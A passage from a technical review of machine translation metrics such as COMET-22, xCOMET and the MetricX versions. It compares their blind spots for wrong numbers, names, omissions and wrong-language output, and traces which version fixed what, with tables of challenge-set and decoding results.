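| BLEU and chrF as input | 95.6% | 72% | 86% | 57% | 81% | 7.9 |
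| Word tags | 96.2% | 71% | 83% | 59% | 84% | 10.3 |
| SMAUG errors | 93.7% | 76% | 85% | 63% | 79% | 11.7 |

Word overlap helped most on DEMETR, where errors usually reduce the match with the reference. On ACES, where overlap is often higher for the incorrect translation, SMAUG errors helped most.

Neither challenge set came from SMAUG, so the ACES results are better evidence of general improvement than a test on SMAUG's own errors would be. The gain on additions is surprising because the synthetic examples contained only wrong names and numbers. The drop on untranslated text, from 85% to 79%, resembles the smaller deduction for copied sources in Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment. Training a metric to check names and numbers may make it penalize text in the wrong language less when the names and numbers are correct.

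On ordinary translations, the word tags raised the average Kendall correlation with MQM ratings from 0.321 to 0.334, while SMAUG errors raised it only to 0.322. Glushkova and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. They did not use any of these metrics for decoding, so it is unclear whether MBR output would contain fewer wrong numbers.

### COMET-22 and the public model

*COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) addressed the weaknesses with an ensemble of two networks instead of artificial errors. One is a DA estimator with COMET's usual design. The other is a tagger that encodes the translation together with the source, the reference or both. It learned from MQM annotations to mark each word piece as "OK" or "BAD", and it also gives overall scores. The share of pieces marked "OK" is another score, and the final result is a weighted average of five scores.

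On the SMAUG challenge set, COMET-22 ranked every negation pair correctly, along with more than 86% of the pairs with a wrong name and more than 65% of those with a wrong number. CometKiwi did better. Of COMET-22's components, the DA estimator did worst overall, and the tagger did best when given only the source. The tagger differs from the DA estimator in its training ratings, word-level training, pretrained encoder and joint encoding of the texts, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

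The improvement did not fully reach the public. In March 2023, COMET's developer, Unbabel (2023), made the single network wmt22-comet-da the default model. Judging by its name and design, this model corresponds to the DA estimator, the weakest component on SMAUG. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues also found poor highlighting of wrong numbers and names with this model. A paper that reports "COMET-22" scores may therefore be using a metric without the tagger's advantages.

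The same release included an improved command for MBR decoding. Unbabel cites an earlier study in which MBR decoding, alone or after a first ranking, reduced major and critical errors by up to 40%. This is compatible with a blind spot for numbers, because a method can reduce severe errors overall while letting through more of one kind.

### How xCOMET learned to mark errors

In *XCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) made error marking central to the metric. The network encodes the translation with the source, the reference or both, then predicts a score and classifies each word piece as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. The XL version has 3.5 billion parameters and the XXL version 10.7 billion.

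Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}$$

The first is the squared error of the predicted score, and the second measures mistakes in the word labels. The weight $\lambda$ changes over three phases.

| Phase | Training data | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 million DA ratings in 36 language pairs | 0 |
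| 2 | MQM annotations in 14 language pairs, with *DEMETR* and artificial hallucinations | 0.983 |
| 3 | about 25,000 translations, each annotated by three MQM raters, with artificial hallucinations | 0.055 |

Each artificial hallucination replaces the translation with a random sentence, replaces it with an unrelated translation whose meaning is close to the source, or repeats a phrase of two to four words up to ten times. *DEMETR* contributes smaller errors, including wrong numbers, replaced names and reversed negation.

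When a reference is available, xCOMET combines four scores:

$$\hat y = \tfrac{1}{9}\,\hat y_{\text{src}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\hat y_{\text{ref}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\hat y_{\text{src+ref}} + \tfrac{2}{9}\,\hat y_{\text{MQM}}$$

The first three are direct predictions from the source, the reference and both. The last is computed from the marked errors, which count 1 point if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical, up to a maximum of 25. One critical error therefore lowers $\hat y_{\text{MQM}}$ by 0.4 and the final score by about 0.09, even if the direct predictions don't change. Errors found by the tagger in the COMET-22 ensemble affect its score in a similar way, but the single network that Unbabel made the default has no such mechanism.

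### xCOMET on small errors and hallucinations

To test this, Guerreiro and colleagues used SMAUG to damage English translations of Chinese and Hebrew texts. They chose only translations in which xCOMET had marked no errors, so any new mark had to come from the damage. The table shows how often xCOMET then marked at least one error.

| Damage | Chinese–English, XL | Chinese–English, XXL | Hebrew–English, XL | Hebrew–English, XXL |
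|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Wrong number | 96.8% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Wrong name | 96.3% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 93.0% |
| Added text | 96.3% | 89.3% | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| Hidden words filled in again | 95.0% | 83.0% | 95.2% | 96.1% |

xCOMET classified most of these errors as critical. For Chinese to English, the XXL model's score fell by a median of about 20 points for reversed negation, wrong numbers and wrong names. In rare cases the score rose, nearly always by less than one point.

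These results are much better than the original COMET-DA's, and the test errors did not come from the program that made the training errors. But the kinds of error were not entirely new, because xCOMET's training data included wrong numbers, replaced names and reversed negation from *DEMETR*. Guerreiro and colleagues think such examples may explain the improvement. However, xCOMET also has a larger encoder, processes the texts together and was trained on error marks, and the study did not test these changes separately.

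Because only apparently perfect translations were selected, the test also can't show how often xCOMET marks correct words as errors. On ordinary WMT translations, its marks matched those of human raters only loosely. The XXL model's F1 score was 0.28 out of 1, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4. In a real candidate pool, false alarms in a correct translation could offset the deduction for a wrong number in another.

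Detecting an error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. xCOMET-XXL marked an error in about 90% of translations with added text, yet in ACES it ranked only 44% of the addition pairs correctly. The size of the deduction also varies with the test. When REBEAL reversed a negation in the reference instead of the translation, xCOMET's score fell by only about 7 points.

Guerreiro and colleagues tested the detection of severe hallucinations on a German-to-English benchmark of more than 3,400 translations, which also includes omissions, wrong names and other errors. The measure is again the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen hallucination below a randomly chosen translation from the rest of the benchmark.

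| Metric | All hallucinations | Wholly unrelated text | Repeated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 0.824 | 0.892 | 0.799 |
| COMET-22 | 0.829 | 0.878 | 0.883 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.902 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.865 | 0.907 | 0.922 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.890 | 0.964 | 0.844 |
| xCOMET-XXL, source only | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.866 |

xCOMET-XXL gave more than 90% of the wholly unrelated translations a score below 10 out of 100. On repeated phrases it did worse than the smaller xCOMET and COMET-22, although its training data included artificial repetition. Overall, it did slightly better without the reference. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that some hallucinations share words with the reference and that xCOMET relies on this overlap too much.

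None of these tests used xCOMET to choose translations. In the one decoding example described earlier, xCOMET still gave a higher score to the translation in which the seller has no stock, an error that changes the customer's answer without changing any number or name.

### Newer versions

Later work has extended the COMET family without repeating Amrhein and Sennrich's count of wrong numbers. *COMET-poly* (2025) introduces one version that also takes other translations of the same source as input, and another that also takes similar texts with their human ratings. Adding a single translation raised the segment-level Kendall correlation from 0.079 to 0.118. Other translations could help reveal a wrong year if most of them agree on the right one, but the correlation doesn't show whether the metric uses them this way.

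TurCOMET's metric for English and Turkish, *xCOMET-XL-TR (v2)*, combines two of the earlier repairs. Following Glushkova and colleagues, it adds five measures of word overlap to xCOMET-XL through a small extra layer.

The older public model, wmt22-comet-da, is still in use. *HexaBee-4B* (October 2026), a paper on a translation system for six languages, uses it to report COMET scores.

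## MetricX and the record of which versions fixed what

Google's MetricX developers also trained their metric on artificial errors. They changed these examples from version to version, and sometimes between the version they entered in the WMT competition and the one they released. The later versions do much better on the kinds of errors the developers chose, which don't include the wrong numbers and names that first drew attention to COMET's blind spots.

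### Perfect copies with poor scores

COMET encodes each text separately, whereas MetricX-23 joins the translation and the reference into one input for the language model mT5. The QE version of MetricX-23 takes the source in place of the reference, so neither version uses all three texts.

In *MetricX-23*, Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) found that the metric failed a basic check from *DEMETR*, which tests whether a reference compared with itself scores higher than a machine translation compared with that reference. A model trained only on DA ratings passed this check in 31% of cases.

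They added synthetic examples to the DA ratings, giving copies of the reference the best score and empty translations the worst. With enough of these examples, the pass rate rose to almost 100%, but the metric became slightly less accurate at ranking ordinary translations of the same segment.

MetricX is trained in two stages, first on the plentiful DA ratings and then on the smaller, more careful set of MQM ratings. The table shows the effect of adding the synthetic examples at different stages. The figures are averages over three training runs of a 3.7-billion-parameter model, and the last two columns show how accurately it ranked translations of the same segment.

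| Synthetic examples in the DA stage | In the MQM stage | Reference check passed | Segment accuracy, English–German | Segment accuracy, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 46.2% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| no | yes | 91.9% | 61.6% | 54.1% |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 61.5% | 53.7% |
| yes | yes | 97.5% | 61.4% | 53.6% |

Models trained on MQM ratings alone usually passed the check in 80% to 90% of cases, even without synthetic examples. The failure therefore seems to come mainly from the DA ratings, and later MQM training only partly corrects it. MQM training can also undo some of what the metric learned in the DA stage. When synthetic examples were used only in the DA stage, the pass rate fell from 91% after that stage to 82% after MQM training.

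The competition version used synthetic examples only in the MQM stage, where they made up about 2% of the data. These examples did not include omissions, repetitions or unrelated text.

### Two metrics called MetricX-23

The public version had a broader training set. Google's *MetricX-23*, the model card for the downloadable models, lists seven kinds of synthetic example. The last column gives their scores in the MQM stage, where 0 is perfect and 25 is worst.

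| Kind | How the developers made it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | removed a sentence, or words from the end | 25 |
| Duplication | repeated the whole translation after a space | 25 |
| Unrelated text | took a random reference of similar length | 25 |
| Gibberish | drew random words from the references | 25 |
| Missing punctuation | removed the final mark from the reference | slightly above 0 |
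| Wrong punctuation | used a Latin mark in, for example, Chinese or Hindi | slightly above 0 |
| Copy of the reference | used the reference as the translation | 0 |

A translation that lacks one sentence gets the same score as gibberish. A human rater would probably mark the missing sentence as one major error, worth 5 points. For decoding, an exaggerated penalty is safer than one that is too small, though the metric might score a good translation badly just because it is concise.

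The developers used few of these examples, with each kind making up between 0.1% and 1% of the data in the DA stage and about 0.05% in the MQM stage. They chose the proportions using a new test set that they damaged in the same ways as the training data. The card doesn't give the resulting accuracy for each kind of damage.

A result for "MetricX-23" can therefore come from either of two versions. The difference matters most for omissions and duplication, because only the public version was trained on examples of them.

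### What improved in MetricX-24

A single MetricX-24 model can score a translation with the source, the reference or both. According to *MetricX-24*, the second training stage now mixes DA ratings with MQM ratings, and both stages include synthetic examples. The developers made seven kinds of synthetic example: empty translations, gibberish, unrelated text, missing content, duplication, missing punctuation and copies of the reference. They tested on all seven but left duplication out of the training data.

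In the first stage they added about one example of each kind for every 100 ordinary ones, and in the second about one for every 5,000. At the second rate, a run as long as the MQM stage of the MetricX-23 submission, which lasted at most 3,000 steps of 256 examples (768,000 in all), would include only about 150 examples of each kind.

The paper compares MetricX-23 with the final hybrid model on a synthetic test set. The table shows how often each metric ranked the better text first.

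| Test | MetricX-23 | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 58% | 96% |
| Duplication | 38% | 99% |
| Unrelated text | 88% | 99% |
| Copy of the reference | 94% | 75% |

MetricX-23 was only slightly better than guessing at detecting missing content, and it scored most duplicated translations above the originals. These low results suggest that the comparison used the competition version, since the public version had been trained on examples of both errors. If so, users of the public MetricX-23 already had part of the improvement.

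The drop on copies of the reference is a regression, which changes to the training data and the inputs could explain. Copies made up about 2% of the second-stage data for the MetricX-23 submission but only about 0.02% for MetricX-24, and the second stage now includes DA ratings, which seem to have caused the original failure. The metric also has to handle three combinations of input instead of one. In MBR decoding, a lower score for an exact copy could make a metric rank a different wording higher even when several samples agree word for word.

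### Synthetic examples or more ratings?

MetricX-24 added both synthetic examples and DA ratings to its second training stage, so comparing it with MetricX-23 can't show which addition helped. The developers therefore trained four versions: one with neither addition, one with only the DA ratings, one with only the synthetic examples, and one with both. If synthetic examples fix a weakness, adding them should raise accuracy with or without the DA ratings.

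The synthetic examples did not help with missing punctuation. This is understandable, because a translation without its full stop differs from a perfect one by only one character, and its assigned score is also close to perfect. Amrhein and Sennrich's smallest penalty for wrong numbers also had almost no effect, probably for the same reason.

The score for duplication rose from 38% to 99% even though the training data contained no duplicated translations. The other synthetic examples may have trained the metric to detect mismatches in length, or the DA ratings or the new input may have helped. The result is encouraging because it is the only one in the table for a kind of error the model was not trained on.

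Despite the 99% figure, MetricX-24 can reward duplication, as it did in the training experiment by Liu and colleagues. The two results may differ because Liu and colleagues used the metric without a reference, so the second copy could be mistaken for a reference.

### What the synthetic test can't show

The developers used the same methods to damage the training and test translations. The sentences were different, but a model could do well on the test by recognizing the type of damage. For instance, a translation cut off before the end is easier to spot than one that omits a clause in the middle and still reads well. Amrhein and Sennrich's retrained COMET likewise improved much more on artificial errors than on real ones.

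Each experiment also used a single random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. A rise from 58% to 96% is far too large to be due to the choice of seed, but small differences between the four versions could be.

The test has no category for wrong numbers, wrong names, reversed negation, copied source text or output in the wrong language. The last of these was the main failure when Liu and colleagues trained on MetricX-24. Performance can vary with the test even for a category the training data covered. For example, MetricX-24 gave empty translations mild scores in the MSLC24 comparison.

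### The public MetricX-24

The public MetricX-24 again differs from the competition version. According to Google's model card, *MetricX-24 (XXL)*, the developers added perfect translations of multi-sentence segments to reduce the metric's bias against long translations. These examples address the shortage of long, error-free texts that Zhang and colleagues later blamed for length bias.

The extra examples probably didn't remove the bias, since Zhang and colleagues still found a slight one in MetricX-24. If they used the public models, their result already reflects those examples. They didn't compare versions with and without them, so the bias might have been larger before the examples were added.

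The public version also limits scores to between 0 and 25, because the model's raw scores sometimes fall slightly outside this range. This could affect decoding, because two excellent candidates with raw scores just below 0 would both receive 0, and the choice between them would depend on how the software breaks ties.

### MetricX-25

For MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues replaced mT5 with Gemma 3, a newer multilingual model of similar size (12 billion parameters). They adapted it to read the whole input at once and added a regression layer that produces the score.

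The input now includes the source and target languages, with the country for languages that have several major varieties. One example pairs the label "English (United Kingdom)" with a translation that uses the American spelling "draft" where the reference has "draught". The input also specifies whether the metric should predict an MQM score or the kind of overall rating that WMT now collects for many languages.

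CometKiwi and earlier versions of MetricX did not have the language label. With it, a metric could in principle reject a Portuguese translation when the task calls for Spanish. But the developers added the label partly to avoid false alarms, for example when part of the source should stay untranslated or when the task is to translate between dialects. None of the seven kinds of synthetic example pairs a translation with the wrong language, so the model may have had few chances to learn that a mismatch is serious. Naming the language was also not enough for the smallest Remedy-R model.

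The training method also changed. Examples with a reference but no source appear only in the first stage, since MQM raters worked from the source. The second stage uses equal amounts of DA and MQM data. Both stages still include a small proportion of the synthetic data from MetricX-24.

Scores for long passages can now exceed 25, but the synthetic examples still have a maximum of 25. A long unrelated passage could in theory be assigned a better score than a real translation with many errors. Juraska and colleagues consider this a small problem because most of the synthetic examples are single sentences.

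The table compares the hybrid models on WMT 2024 data, with a reference. Both measures are percentages showing how well the metric agrees with human rankings.

| Language pair | Segments, MetricX-24 | Segments, MetricX-25 | Systems, MetricX-24 | Systems, MetricX-25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 53.2 | 55.5 | 87.4 | 85.8 |
| English–Spanish | 68.5 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 53.9 | 57.7 | 89.7 | 92.0 |

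MetricX-25 is better at ordering translations of one segment, which is the task in decoding. The paper reports only this kind of agreement with raters and gives no results for omissions, duplication or unrelated text. Keeping the synthetic data doesn't guarantee that the fixes still work after the change of language model and training method. MSLC25, the challenge set on low-quality output that WMT lists, may provide some of the missing results.

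### Decoding with later metrics

No later study appears to have repeated Amrhein and Sennrich's count of wrong numbers and names with a newer utility metric. The closest is the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, which recorded broader types of error. They used the public models, so their MetricX-23 had presumably been trained on examples of omissions and duplicated text.

The table shows how widespread the loss of accuracy was. It gives their results for each type of text as the average MQM penalty for accuracy errors, where lower is better.

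| Text | Greedy decoding | COMET-22 | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.59 | 1.63 |
| English–German reviews | 2.32 | 1.79 | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| English–German social media | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| English–German speech | 1.77 | 1.94 | 3.65 | 2.44 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.03 | 2.79 | 3.14 | 3.21 |
| Chinese–English reviews | 1.23 | 1.75 | 2.24 | 2.36 |
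| Chinese–English manuals | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.19 |

With MetricX-23 or xCOMET as the utility, accuracy was worse than with greedy decoding for six of the seven types of text. The exception was German reviews, where all three metrics improved accuracy. Only a few of the differences were statistically significant, because each type contributes a fraction of the 400 segments per language pair.

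Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the problem comes partly from MetricX's input. In MBR decoding, MetricX-23 compares a candidate only with the pseudo-references, without the source. If many samples contain the same fluent mistake, a candidate that also contains it agrees better with the others. MetricX-24 and MetricX-25 can also take the source as input, which might help, but the study predates MetricX-25 and didn't test MetricX-24.

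Combining metrics worked better than any single one. For each of $K$ metrics, Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and then chose the candidate with the lowest average rank:

$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c \in C} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{rank}_k(c)$$

Using ranks makes metrics with different scales comparable. A candidate that benefits from a blind spot in one metric gets a poor average rank if the other metrics rank it low. The best combination included MetricX, COMET-22, CometKiwi, BLEURT and several string metrics. Human raters judged its choices significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it was the best method in five of the six language pairs. For Chinese-to-English manuals, its accuracy penalty was 0.96, compared with 1.38 for greedy decoding. Combining metrics works around the blind spots without repairing any metric, and it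 can't help with an error that none of the metrics penalizes.

Choosing translations with a language model designed to judge text doesn't avoid the problem either. Pombal and colleagues used two such judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, for Chinese-to-English MBR decoding. Each judge's choices scored better with that judge but worse with every metric made for translation. The study didn't count errors, so it doesn't show which ones the judges missed.

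### xCOMET on social media

xCOMET's success on artificial errors doesn't extend to every kind of text. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) compares its scores with human ratings of translated social media posts. Translations without errors had an average xCOMET score of 0.568, while those with severe errors averaged 0.743. CometKiwi also scored the severely flawed group higher, by 7%.

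In 29% of the validation samples, xCOMET gave a score above 0.7 to a translation that people rated 1 or lower. Cultural errors were more common among these samples (47%) than in the full dataset (26%). The paper attributes the high scores to literal translation, which stays close to the source but can miss the meaning of slang or an allusion.

This is strong evidence that xCOMET is unreliable for such posts as a group, but weaker evidence about decoding, because a group average doesn't show how the metric ranks two translations of the same post. Posts that are hard to translate well may also differ in other ways that raise the score.

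### Software as part of the version

Even a model's exact name may not fully identify a metric. Zouhar and colleagues ran the single-network COMET-22 on the same translations with two versions of its software. The older version gave a lower average score for English to German (0.796 instead of 0.837) but a higher one for English to Chinese (0.911 instead of 0.862).

They also tested less precise arithmetic, which saves time and memory. Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. With 8-bit numbers, the average score for English to German rose from 0.822 to 0.852, while the share of system pairs ranked in the same order as by humans fell from 88.5% to 38.5%. MBR decoding requires many comparisons, so researchers have a reason to run the metric at lower precision. If the precision is too low, a bad choice of translation may come from the arithmetic rather than from what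 the metric learned.

### The record by version

The table lists the main results for each version. "Decoding" means the weakness affected translations chosen with the metric, and "training" means it affected a system trained on the metric. "Test set" means the evidence comes only from prepared texts. "Fixed" applies only to the test named in the row, "reduced" means a partial improvement, and "open" means the weakness remains in that version.

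| Version | Weakness | Test and result | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wmt20-comet-da | Wrong numbers and names | Amrhein and Sennrich: 7.2% of numbers wrong | decoding | reduced by retraining, open in the original |
| wmt21-comet-mqm | Wrong numbers and names | Amrhein and Sennrich: 16.6% of numbers wrong | decoding | open |
| COMET-22, ensemble | Wrong numbers | SMAUG: over 65% of pairs correct | test set | reduced |
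| COMET-22, single network | Wrong but related language | Zouhar and colleagues: Russian instead of Ukrainian costs 0.025 | test set | open |
| COMET-22, single network | Inaccurate translation | Kovacs and colleagues: worse for five of seven types of text | decoding | open |
| CometKiwi | Invented details | ACES, 2023: 73% of pairs correct | test set | reduced |
| CometKiwi | Wrong language | Tan and colleagues: Chinese chosen for Icelandic | decoding | open |
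| xCOMET | Wrong numbers, names and negation | SMAUG: error marked in at least 90% of cases | test set | reduced |
| xCOMET | Copied source | MSLC24: average score of 82 out of 100 | test set | open |
| xCOMET | Inaccurate translation | Kovacs and colleagues: worse for six of seven types of text | decoding | open |
| MetricX-23, probably as submitted | Missing content and duplication | Synthetic test: 58% and 38% correct | test set | open |
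| MetricX-23, public | Inaccurate translation | Kovacs and colleagues: worse for six of seven types of text | decoding | open |
| MetricX-24 | Missing content and unrelated text | Synthetic test: 96% and 99% correct | test set | fixed |
| MetricX-24 | Duplication | Synthetic test: 99% correct, but Liu and colleagues found it rewarded | test set and training | reduced |
| MetricX-24 | Copy of the reference marked down | Synthetic test: 75% correct, after 94% for MetricX-23 | test set | open |
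| MetricX-24 | Wrong language | Liu and colleagues: 92.4% of output after training | training | open |
| MetricX-24 | Wrong numbers | no known test | none | untested |
| MetricX-25 | Missing content, duplication and unrelated text | no result from the developers | none | untested |
| MetricX-25 | Wrong language and copied source | language labels added, no result from the developers | none | untested |
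| MetricX-25 | Wrong numbers and names | no known test | none | untested |
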